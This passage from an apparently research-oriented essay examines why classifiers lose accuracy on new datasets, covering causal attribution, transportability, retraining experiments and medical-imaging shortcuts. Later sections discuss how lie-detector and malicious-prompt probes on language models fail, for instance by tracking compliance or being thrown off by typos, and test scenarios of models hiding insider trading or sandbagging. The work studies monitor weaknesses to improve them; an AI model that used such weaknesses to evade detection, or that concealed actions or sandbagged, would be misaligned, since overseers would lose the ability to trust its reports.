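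They also studied Camelyon-17, a tumour-detection dataset of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. They trained a linear classifier for each hospital on features from a standard image network and tested it on the other four, giving 20 pairings. They attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in P(X), the distribution of images, and little to changes in P(Y|X). As support, they cited earlier findings that adapting to unlabelled target images improves performance on this dataset.

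With only two nodes, an image and a label, this split is the same kind that Cai and colleagues' method gives, except in how interactions are handled. It also applies only to one set of image features, and as with the satellite images, a gap can move from covariate to concept shift when the features change. The direction of the arrow is also debatable. Zhang and colleagues drew it from image to label because pathologists label the images by looking at them. If the label stood for the disease itself, the arrow would run the other way, because the tumour causes the tissue's appearance.

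*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to software that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. The data covered 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. The researchers separated the mechanism that produces the scan from the one that produces the annotation, and measured performance by how much the software's outlines overlapped with the annotators'.

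| What differed between training and test | Attributed to annotation (%) | Attributed to scans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| The imaging centre | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |

On average, the method assigned the larger share to the mechanism that Gordaliza and colleagues had meant to change, which is encouraging. But every spread is larger than its average, so the method is unreliable for any single pairing. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to check the shares against synthetic data with known answers.

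### When a result carries over to a new population

Attribution requires labelled data from both datasets. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, studied what researchers can conclude about a new population before measuring the result there. They use a selection diagram, which is a causal graph with an added node S that has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. The missing arrows matter most, because each one means the researchers assume that a mechanism is the same in both populations. A result is transportable if the diagram, the source data and what is known about the target determine a single value for it.

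In one of their examples, researchers in Los Angeles run a trial of a treatment and measure its effect in each age group z. People in New York are older on average. If S points only to age, the effect in New York is the average of the effects in the age groups, weighted by New York's ages:

$$P^{*}(y\mid do(x))=\sum_{z}P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^{*}(z)$$

Here do(x) means that the experimenters set the treatment to x, and the asterisk marks New York.

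Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't influence the treatment's effect but tends to rise with age, and New Yorkers have more of it. The Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged if New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier, but it needs adjusting if they have more skill because they are older. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one.

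The same reasoning applies to a classifier's accuracy. Suppose the developers of the two-cue classifier have unlabelled target e-mails, and the cues agree on 50% of them, down from 77% in the source. If S points only to the shortcut, the core cue is still right 80% of the time, so 50% agreement means that the shortcut, and therefore the classifier, is now right only half the time. If S points only to the core cue, that cue must now be right only half the time, and the classifier, which follows the shortcut, is still 95% accurate. If S points to both, the unlabelled e-mails are consistent with any accuracy from 0% to 100%, so the result is not transportable.

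*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) extends the theory to arbitrary selection diagrams. If S points to every variable, the source provides no information about the target.

### Bounds when no single answer exists

Even when a result isn't transportable, the diagram may limit how large the classifier's error can be. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a way to compute the highest error a classifier could have in any target consistent with the source data and the diagram. The method searches over all models that reproduce the source data and share the mechanisms the diagram holds fixed, letting everything else vary.

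In a simulated example of the problem, the label has ten causes. An extra variable, W, makes up for the noise in the label in both sources but not in the target. Another variable, Z, is an effect of the label and has the same mechanism in the sources and the target.

| What the classifier uses | Error, source 1 (%) | Error, source 2 (%) | Error, target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1 | 4 | 49 |
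| The causes only | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The effect Z only | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The first classifier does best on the sources, but its error was 90% in the worst target found. A search for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error found one that uses Z alone. The selection diagram shows why, since it has no arrow from S to Z. The result also fits Nastl and Hardt's finding that anti-causal features can help in new domains.

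When the mechanism for colour in ColoredMNIST could vary freely, the worst-case error was about 95% for a network with ordinary training, 90% for one trained on its worst group, and 65% for one trained to rely on stable relationships. Guessing would give 50%, and a network that sees only greyscale images has a worst-case error of 25%. Both training methods meant to improve robustness therefore still did worse than guessing in the worst case, although training on stable relationships reduced the error considerably.

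A bound of this kind can show that an explanation of an observed gap is wrong, but it doesn't explain the gap itself. If a classifier's measured error on a new dataset is well above the bound, at least one mechanism that the diagram holds fixed must have changed.

### Where the assumptions fail for text

The attribution method assumes that researchers know the causal graph and have observed all its variables, that mechanisms change independently, and that every value found in the target data also occurs in the source data. These assumptions are plausible for some hospital records, but all of them are doubtful for collections of text.

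Choosing the graph is difficult because the direction of the arrow between text and label depends on how each dataset was made. The arrow runs from label to text if people set out to write attacks, since their intention shaped the text, and from text to label if annotators judged existing prompts. A collection that combines both kinds has no single correct graph. For the two-cue e-mails, wrongly drawing the arrows from the cues to the label would assign 34.7 points of the gap to P(y|c,s) and 10.3 to P(c,s), instead of assigning all 45 to the shortcut's mechanism. Zhang and colleagues argue that attributions from a wrong graph may still be reasonable, though less concise. But these would mislead a developer choosing a repair, because they suggest two separate faults, as Cai and colleagues' split did.

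Later work hasn't removed this requirement. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) still describes Budhathoki and colleagues' method as starting from "a correctly assumed causal graph". *ShapShift* (2026) points out that Feng and colleagues' method only requires dividing the variables into two groups, which is easier to justify but less informative about causes.

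Text datasets rarely record the variables a useful causal graph needs, such as the writer's purpose or the instructions to annotators. Without them, the graph has only two nodes, the whole text and its label, and the gap can be attributed only to covariate shift or concept shift. The photographs of faces avoided this problem only because the researchers had generated them from known attributes.

The mechanisms are also unlikely to change independently, since a new text dataset usually brings new authors, new topics and new labelling rules together. The algorithm will still calculate a loss for the new topics under the old rules, but there is no dataset with that combination to check the figure against.

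Poor overlap would be as much of a problem here as for Cai and colleagues' method, especially with datasets as easy to tell apart as Fomin's. If every e-mail in the source is harmless, reweighting the source cannot make it represent malicious e-mails.

### Why a share does not identify an internal feature

The method would attribute no part of a transfer gap to any of a network's internal features, however badly that feature misled the classifier, and more data would not change this. A trained network computes its activations from the input by a fixed rule. In a graph that runs from the text to the activations to the output, the mechanism for every activation is therefore the same on both datasets, and the method assigns a share of zero to any mechanism that hasn't changed.

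SAE features in the same layer don't cause one another, but they all depend on the same text. A graph of these features that left out the text would therefore omit a common cause of all its variables, which the method doesn't allow.

A held-out-dataset gap has the opposite problem because both models are tested on the same data. No mechanism in those data differs, so every share is zero. The relevant difference is in the training data, and measuring its effect requires retraining.

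Even a correct share for a data mechanism does not explain how the classifier works internally. The calculation uses only the classifier's loss on each example, so two networks that always give the same outputs get the same shares, even if their internal features differ. For example, in the version of the two-cue classifier where the greeting and the signature are identical copies of the shortcut, the classifier could give the greeting a weight of 2.94 and ignore the signature, do the reverse, or split the weight equally. The mechanism that links formatting to the label gets all 45 points in each case.

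Zhang and colleagues met this limit in their experiment with faces. They changed how often men and women wore lipstick and how often smiling people had their mouths open, and attributed most of the lost accuracy to lipstick. To support this, they needed separate evidence that the classifier relied more on lipstick than on open mouths, and used what they call an "ad-hoc heuristic". Lipstick was easier to predict from the network's internal features (an AUC of 0.968, compared with 0.927 for an open mouth) and much more strongly correlated with gender (−0.84 compared with −0.04). This makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that the classifier used lipstick.

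Repeating the attribution after an ablation could connect the two kinds of evidence. If a researcher removes both copies of the shortcut from the classifier, the share attributed to the formatting mechanism falls from 45 points to zero. If the researcher removes only the greeting, the share also falls to zero if the greeting carried all the weight, but stays at 45 points if the signature carried half or all of it.

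## Experiments that change the suspected cause

To find out what a classifier would have learned from different examples, a researcher has to change the training data and train again. Attribution and ablation don't show this, because attribution compares datasets as they are and ablation alters a classifier that is already trained.

### Four scores

Suppose most harmless e-mails in a training set have a greeting and a signature and most malicious ones don't, while in a new dataset this formatting is equally common in both classes. A researcher suspects that a detector has a transfer gap because it learned to treat the formatting as a sign of harmlessness. To test this, they make a second version of the training set, adding greetings and signatures to some malicious e-mails and deleting them from some harmless ones until the formatting no longer predicts the label. They then train one detector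 on each version and test both on familiar data, where the formatting still predicts the label, and on the new dataset.

| Training data | Accuracy, familiar data (%) | Accuracy, new dataset (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link intact | 92 | 72 | 20 |
| Link broken | 89 | 77 | 12 |

The cue's share is the difference between the two gaps:

$$(92-72)-(89-77)=20-12=8$$

So the formatting cue accounts for 8 of the 20 points. The other 12 remain unexplained, because they occur even in a detector trained on data where formatting was not linked to the label. Removing that link raised accuracy on the new data by 5 points and lowered it by 3 on the familiar data, where the formatting was useful.

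For a fair comparison, the two training sets must differ only in the link. Discarding examples to break the link also shrinks the training set, so researchers should compare the result with that of a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random. Edited text may contain traces of the editing, so as a second control they could rewrite greetings and signatures without changing which e-mails have them. They must also test the models on the same examples. *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, a 2026 audit of tuberculosis detection from chest X-rays, excluded suspected duplicate images, retrained, and compared the old and new models on identical test images. The gains on outside data varied between training runs, and substantial gaps remained.

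The 8 points are the part of the gap that the developers would have avoided by breaking the link. The original detector can have lost more than that when the link failed. Suppose the shortcut in the two-cue example agrees with the label 95% of the time in the source and 75% in the target, while the core cue's agreement falls from 80% to 68%. The original classifier follows the shortcut, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 75%. The whole 20-point gap comes from the shortcut, and a Shapley attribution would assign all of it there. A classifier trained with the link broken follows the core cue instead and scores 80% and 68%. Its gap is 12 points, so comparing the four scores attributes only 8 points to the shortcut. The second classifier is affected by the core cue's decline, which the first wasn't, and it is also 7 points less accurate on the target. To measure how much accuracy the original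 classifier lost because the link failed, the researcher can restore the link in target examples and test that classifier on them.

A full explanation of the accuracy gap needs experiments on both the training data and the trained classifier. Changing a correlation in the training data affects everything the classifier learns from it, including features that researchers can't find inside the model. This can show that a difference in the data causes part of the gap, but it can't identify the internal features responsible. Researchers can test whether the errors depend on a particular feature by removing it from the trained classifier, though this doesn't explain why the classifier learned it.

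### Hospital markers in X-rays

Some of the oldest examples come from medical imaging, because X-rays contain many traces of the hospital that took them. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes a rule that ignored the image and used only how common pneumonia was in each of two hospital systems. This rule had an AUC of 0.861 on the systems' combined data. A network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on the combined data but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two separately, probably because recognising the hospital system helped only when the data were mixed. *When More is Less* (2023) points out that developers can create a link between hospital and disease by adding a second hospital's data to a training set, if the disease is more common at one of the hospitals.

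In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two imaging centres, and deliberately linked the condition to the centre to study the effect. In the training set, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one centre, and in the test set 90% came from the other. The average AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 when neither set had a link. Networks trained with the link weren't tested on data without one, and networks trained without it weren't tested on data with the reversed link, so the difference of 0.23 doesn't separate the effect of the training link from the effect of reversing it in the test.

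Viviano and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether saliency maps can diagnose such failures. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a network's output, and a map that highlights a shoulder instead of the heart looks like evidence of a shortcut. They tried several training methods meant to make networks ignore everything outside a marked region, then measured how much the highlighted pixels overlapped with that region (1 is a perfect match). In a second task, detecting pneumonia, they linked the disease to whether the X-ray passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, and reversed this link in the test.

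| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffle the pixels outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Penalise changes in activations when those pixels are shuffled | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalise saliency outside the region | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Methods that produced better saliency maps did not reliably generalise better. On pneumonia, penalising outside saliency produced the best maps, but the network did no better than guessing. The method with the highest AUC had slightly worse maps than ordinary training. On the heart task, the same method raised the overlap by half but improved AUC by only 0.03, which is within the variation between training runs.

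In artificial images where the misleading cue was a box in a fixed corner, classifiers with better maps did generalise better. One likely reason for the difference is that real cues can lie inside the marked region or, like overall brightness, have no particular location. Viviano and colleagues also caution that they used small samples and extreme shifts. Researchers still develop methods of this kind, such as *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), which trains a second network to recognise the confounder and trains the classifier to make its visual explanations differ from that network's.

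*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* came closer to the four-score design. It compared models trained on X-rays with and without printed text, testing both on images with and without the text. Models trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the text was missing, while models trained without it did well either way. But the models' task was to recognise whether an X-ray was a frontal view, so this is only indirect evidence about diagnosis at a new hospital.

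Other researchers add artificial markers, which gives them more control. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses small squares as stand-ins for hospital tags and treatment devices. The squares predict the diagnosis in the training data but are equally common in both classes in the test data. *ICON decomposition* (2026) adds a microscope artefact to a chosen percentage of the melanoma images in a skin cancer dataset, which varies the strength of the link between artefact and diagnosis. If this link causes a classifier to rely on the artefact, reliance should rise with the percentage. At 0%, the classifier can't have learned to use the artefact, so any method that still measures strong reliance in the classifier's final layers must be wrong.

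Changing only the test data takes less work and can show that an explanation is incomplete. *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026) examines whether a model failed on outside data because many of the recordings came from a differently shaped ultrasound probe. On recordings from the matching probe type alone, the model still performed far worse than at the original site, so the mismatch explained only part of the gap. Without such matching, a comparison between hospitals can be hard to interpret. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), scoliosis made up 80% of one test set and 35% of the other, and the images in the second set were also brighter. The organisers warned against attributing the performance gap to the hospital alone.

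The design also works only if the link is absent from the new dataset. According to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, the same shortcuts can be present in both internal and external data, so a test on external data may not reveal them.

### Lie detectors that track compliance

The most informative recent test involves probes trained to detect lying from a language model's activations. In most of their training data, true answers differ from false ones in other ways too. For example, a model told to state a fact follows the instruction only when its answer is true, so a probe could learn to recognise compliance instead of truth.

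To check this, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three datasets in which the usual links run backwards:

- **Compliance.** The instructions require an answer in, say, square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong answer is in square ones, so only the wrong answer complies.
- **Likelihood.** The model plays a game that awards points for false answers. After many rounds, it gives the false answer to the next question a much higher probability than the true one.
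- **Persona belief.** The instructions describe a character who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 is 13, but leave the model free to disagree.

They tested eight earlier probes and a version of one that they had adapted to conversations. On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of the nine scored below chance on the compliance dataset, with AUCs between 0.03 and 0.39. These probes usually ranked false answers as more truthful than true ones, as we would expect if they followed compliance. The ninth scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on persona belief, so it wasn't a reliable detector of truth either. The failure was less widespread in two of Google's Gemma models. Seven of the nine probes scored below 0.5 on compliance in one model, and four did in the other.

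Von Klinski and colleagues then added questions to the adapted probe's training data, which had consisted of true and false statements about cities and Spanish words. The questions came with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so the true answer went against the instruction and was also the less likely one. The researchers also added a third topic, chemical symbols, but this made almost no difference. The new probe scored 1.000 on all three datasets.

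This success was partly built in, since they had designed the training examples to separate truth from compliance and likelihood. A better test used answers that language models had given while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, together with the same models' normal, correct answers. Von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after an ordinary assistant prompt, where the true answer fits the instructions, and after the character's prompt, where the false answer does. The answers were the same in both tests, so the results for Llama give all four scores of the train-by-test design:

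| Probe's training data | AUC, assistant prompt | AUC, character prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of fact | 0.976 | 0.885 | 0.091 |
| Instruction-conflicting answers as well | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.002 |

The new training data removed almost the whole gap without lowering the score under the assistant prompt. This is good evidence that the earlier data caused the gap, but not that compliance alone did, because the added questions also reversed the link between truth and likelihood. The new data only weakened the link between truth and compliance, which was evidently enough. The three formats had equal weight and only one reversed the link, so true answers still complied in two thirds of the examples.

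Von Klinski and colleagues tested the new probe only on their own character and confounder datasets, not on an outside benchmark such as Liars' Bench, which they cite, so we don't know whether it also does better on independent datasets. The character questions differ from the probe's training topics, so its success there is some evidence of generalisation. But its lead is smaller on other models, and on Gemma 3 one earlier probe scored higher under the character prompts (0.934, compared with 0.900 for the new one).

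Passing the three confounder tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on new data either. On Gemma 4, a probe that reads the model's activations after the model is asked "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on all three tests, but only 0.171 under the character prompts. Some other cue must have caused the failure, and von Klinski and colleagues expect there are many they haven't found.

### A real cause that explains little of the gap

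An experiment can identify a real cause of errors that has little to do with the gap between datasets. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that typos are one such cause. A single typo rotates a language model's activations at that word by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but most of the effect disappears within about ten tokens (words or parts of words). Detectors of malicious prompts often use the activations at the end of the user's message, so typos near the end can cause errors.

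They trained a linear probe on 29 datasets and tested it on held-out prompts from the same datasets, both unchanged and with an average of 3.3 characters changed. They then tried adding random typing mistakes to the training prompts as one remedy. As another, they appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens after each message and trained the probe on the activations at the end of that text, where the effect of a typo has mostly faded. The table gives the share of malicious prompts that each probe caught when it flagged 1% of harmless ones.

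| Probe | Clean prompts (%) | Prompts with typos (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean prompts | 97.4 | 85.4 | 12.0 |
| Trained with typing mistakes | 97.5 | 93.8 | 3.7 |
| Read after the fixed text | 99.3 | 98.7 | 0.6 |

The first two rows follow the same design as the e-mail example, except that the experiment changes the classifier's exposure to typos instead of a feature's link to the label. Adding typos to the training data removed 8.3 points of the 12-point loss. The prompts kept their meaning and their true labels, so the typos caused the loss.

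The gap between datasets was much larger. When David and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, without adding typos, average AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. (The average covers only the seven datasets with both classes.) At the same 1% false-alarm rate, the linear probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts on average. Adding typos lowered this average by another 3.5 points.

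That average understates the effect of typos on some datasets because it includes others where the probe already missed nearly everything and could hardly get worse. On datasets where the probe still worked well, typos reduced its performance about as much as on familiar data.

The fixed text removed nearly all the loss from typos on familiar data. On unfamiliar datasets, it raised the share of malicious prompts caught only from 38.9% to 47.2%, and the loss from typos was 4.5 points with the text, compared with 3.5 without it. Sensitivity to small changes near the end of a message may contribute to the gap between datasets, but most of that gap has other causes.

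The choice of left-out dataset mattered much more than the type of probe. On one collection of harmless conversations with software tools, all five types wrongly flagged more than 97% of the examples. David and colleagues conclude that the probes learn a mixture of the user's intent and surface properties of particular datasets. This is plausible, but LODO can't identify which properties they are. It measures only the combined effect of removing a dataset's topics, formatting, authors and labelling rules.

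### Keeping a feature out during training

Another kind of experiment leaves the training examples alone but prevents the classifier from using some of the information in them.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) compares this with ablating a finished classifier, using photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, most of which show the bird against a matching background. The classifiers score each image for readable concepts, such as features of the bird or the background, then combine these scores. Retraining with only the bird concepts improved performance in the hardest groups by 0.06 to 0.13. For one type of classifier, the researchers also deleted the weights of the background concepts without retraining. This raised the score for landbirds on water by 0.40, but lowered it by 0.23 for waterbirds on land and by 0.53 for waterbirds on water. The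 deletion upset the balance between the classes, so it was a poor test of how well a classifier could do without the background.

The same idea can be applied to directions inside a language model. In 2025 Casademunt and colleagues introduced a method that uses automatic descriptions to find unwanted concepts and ablates them during fine-tuning to reduce misaligned behaviour. Yoo and Skapars applied a related approach to probes in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). They trained probes to detect deception in role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. In one, a model acting as a trader could write a report that concealed its use of inside information. In another, the model deliberately did badly on some tasks, which researchers call sandbagging.

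They first found the 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. A probe limited to these components separated honest from deceptive answers well on every target dataset when it trained on that dataset (AUCs of 0.87 to 0.95), so the components contained the necessary information. This left open whether a probe trained on role-playing alone would do better if it could use only some of them.

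| Directions available to the probe | AUC, insider trading report | AUC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For the last row, Yoo and Skapars repeatedly added whichever component most improved the score on labelled target examples. The probe still learned its weights from role-playing alone, so a probe restricted to the right components can transfer well. They treat these scores as an upper limit, because a developer facing a new dataset wouldn't have those labels.

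Two simpler ways of choosing the components did not work reliably. Choosing those with the largest weights in the source probe gave about the same scores as using all the activations. Using the weights of a probe trained on the target instead worked well for the insider trading report but gave a score below chance on sandbagging. This is probably because a direction transfers only if it relates to the label similarly in both datasets, and each ranking uses only one dataset. The source ranking would select the shortcut in the two-cue example. The target ranking could select a direction that predicts deception in the target but honesty in the source, so a probe trained on the source would learn the wrong sign for the target.

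The language model did better, even though it used no target data. It read the training examples at the two extremes of each component, described the difference, and estimated how well that difference would detect deception elsewhere. One component it chose contrasts denying or deflecting with giving specific details. Its choices closed 78% of the difference between the first and last rows for the insider trading report, but only 25% for sandbagging. The 19 components that vary most did much worse on both datasets, so the benefit didn't come simply from using fewer directions.

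The study used one language model and one training dataset, with only 231 clearly labelled examples. Yoo and Skapars also state that they have not tested causally whether the components encode what their descriptions suggest. Their results show that a better choice of directions would close much of the gap, but they don't identify which difference between role-playing and the other datasets leads the probe to rely on directions that fail to transfer.

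### A study that would explain a gap

A five-step study that combined these methods could trace the cause from the data, through what the classifier learns, to its errors.

1. **Name the difference in the data.** The researcher states it in a form that others can check, such as "formatting agrees with the label in 90% of familiar e-mails and 50% of new ones", and measures it in both datasets before training anything.
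2. **Show that it changes what the classifier learns.** They train classifiers with the link at several strengths, with everything else equal and several random seeds at each strength. Both the gap and the classifier's reliance on the feature should grow with the link.
3. **Show that the learned feature carries the error.** They remove the feature together with its suspected substitutes and measure the effect on both datasets. They do this in classifiers trained with the link and in classifiers trained without it.
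4. **Report the share explained, with controls.** Removing random features, or making disturbances of the same size, should not shrink the gap as much. Neither should breaking the link between the label and an irrelevant cue. The report should give the range across seeds and the changes in accuracy on each dataset, as well as the change in the gap.
5. **Predict the gap on an unused dataset.** They measure the link there, write down a prediction, and only then test the classifiers.

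In the e-mail example, suppose that removing the formatting feature and its substitutes gives these gaps:

| Training data | Gap, feature intact (points) | Gap, feature removed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Link intact | 20 | 14 |
| Link broken | 12 | 12 |

Of the original 20 points, 6 come from the detector's use of the formatting feature, 2 come from something else it learned from the link, and 12 are unrelated to the link. The lower row is a check, because if removing the feature also shrank the gap for a detector trained without the link, the ablation would be doing something other than undoing what the detector learned from the link.

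For the prediction, suppose the formatting agrees with the label 70% of the time in a third dataset, halfway between the 90% in the familiar data and the 50% in the first new dataset. Accuracy is an average over examples, so if the other differences between datasets affect both detectors equally, half the fall in agreement should have half the effect. The original detector's gap should then be 4 points larger than the other detector's. This predicts only the difference between the two gaps, because the size of each also depends on how hard the third dataset is. Other methods try to forecast performance on new data directly. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for medical AI that needs no external data. These forecasts are a useful benchmark, because an explanation gains little support from a successful prediction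 if it predicts no better than they do.

A held-out-dataset gap needs a slightly different experiment. In Fomin's study, the probe trained with the half-malicious dataset scored 94.5% on it, and the probe trained without it scored 69.1%, a gap of 25.4 points. A researcher who suspects that the dataset's malicious prompts have a particular style could train a third probe with the dataset included, but with its training prompts rewritten so that the style no longer predicts the label, and test it on the original test prompts. Unlike Fomin's removals, this experiment changes the probe that has the advantage. If the third probe scored 84.5%, the style would account for 10 of the 25.4 points. If it still scored 94.5%, the first probe's advantage would have to come from something else.

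### What the mediation step assumes

The second and third steps together make a claim about mediation. The link in the training data affects the gap through an intermediate variable, the learned feature, which statisticians call a mediator. Let G(d, m) be the gap of a detector trained with the link (d = 1) or without it (d = 0), with the feature in the state it has after training with the link (m = 1) or without it (m = 0). The link's total effect then splits into two parts:

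$$G(1,1)-G(0,0)=\underbrace{[G(1,1)-G(1,0)]}_{\text{through the feature}}+\underbrace{[G(1,0)-G(0,0)]}_{\text{by other routes}}$$

In the example, 20 − 12 = (20 − 14) + (14 − 12), or 8 = 6 + 2.

The split first requires that the change to the training data alters only the link. This can fail if the formatting is correlated with topic, for example because only office e-mails have signatures. Discarding e-mails to break the link would then also change the mix of topics, and the 8 points would include the effect of that change.

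In studies of people, researchers can often only observe a mediator, so they have to assume that no hidden factor affects both it and the outcome. Comparing finished networks has the same problem. Networks with stronger formatting features might also have larger accuracy gaps because longer training causes both. A major advantage of experiments on networks is that researchers can avoid this problem by setting the feature directly. Comparisons without intervention can be misleading, as with the attention heads that predicted the nesting rule but interfered with it.

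Setting the feature to the right value is harder. G(1, 0) requires the state the feature would have had if the detector had been trained on data without the link, but two networks trained separately may have no matching features. Researchers therefore usually remove the feature instead. Removal may change the feature too much, if a detector trained without the link would still have used it a little, or produce activations that never occur naturally.

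Redundant features can also distort the split. If the researcher removes a feature for greetings but misses one for signatures, the gap might stay at 20 points, and the calculation would assign all 8 points to "other routes" and none to formatting. A small mediated share is therefore weak evidence against an explanation until the researcher has also removed the likely substitutes.

When formatting predicts most training labels, a detector can also fail to learn subtler signs of an attack in the text, because learning them would barely improve its predictions on the training data. Removing the formatting feature afterwards doesn't supply those signs, so the resulting loss of accuracy counts as a separate route, even though the detector's reliance on formatting caused it. Refitting the last layer would recover some of the lost accuracy if earlier layers still represent those signs, but not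 if the network never learned them.

The split can also depend on the order of the changes. Instead of removing the feature from the first detector, a researcher could add it to the second, if the two networks are similar enough. If that raised the gap from 12 to 15 points, the feature would account for 3 points instead of 6. The figures differ because the feature widens the gap more when combined with the other things the first detector learned from the link. Both are correct, and a careful study would report both.

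A successful prediction on an unused dataset makes it less likely that these assumptions have failed badly, but the explanation can still be wrong if its cue tends to vary with the real one. If e-mails with signatures are also longer in every dataset, predictions based on signatures will be accurate even when the detector responds to length. The final test is therefore most useful on a dataset where the rival explanations predict different gaps, such as one with short e-mails that have signatures and long e-mails that don't.
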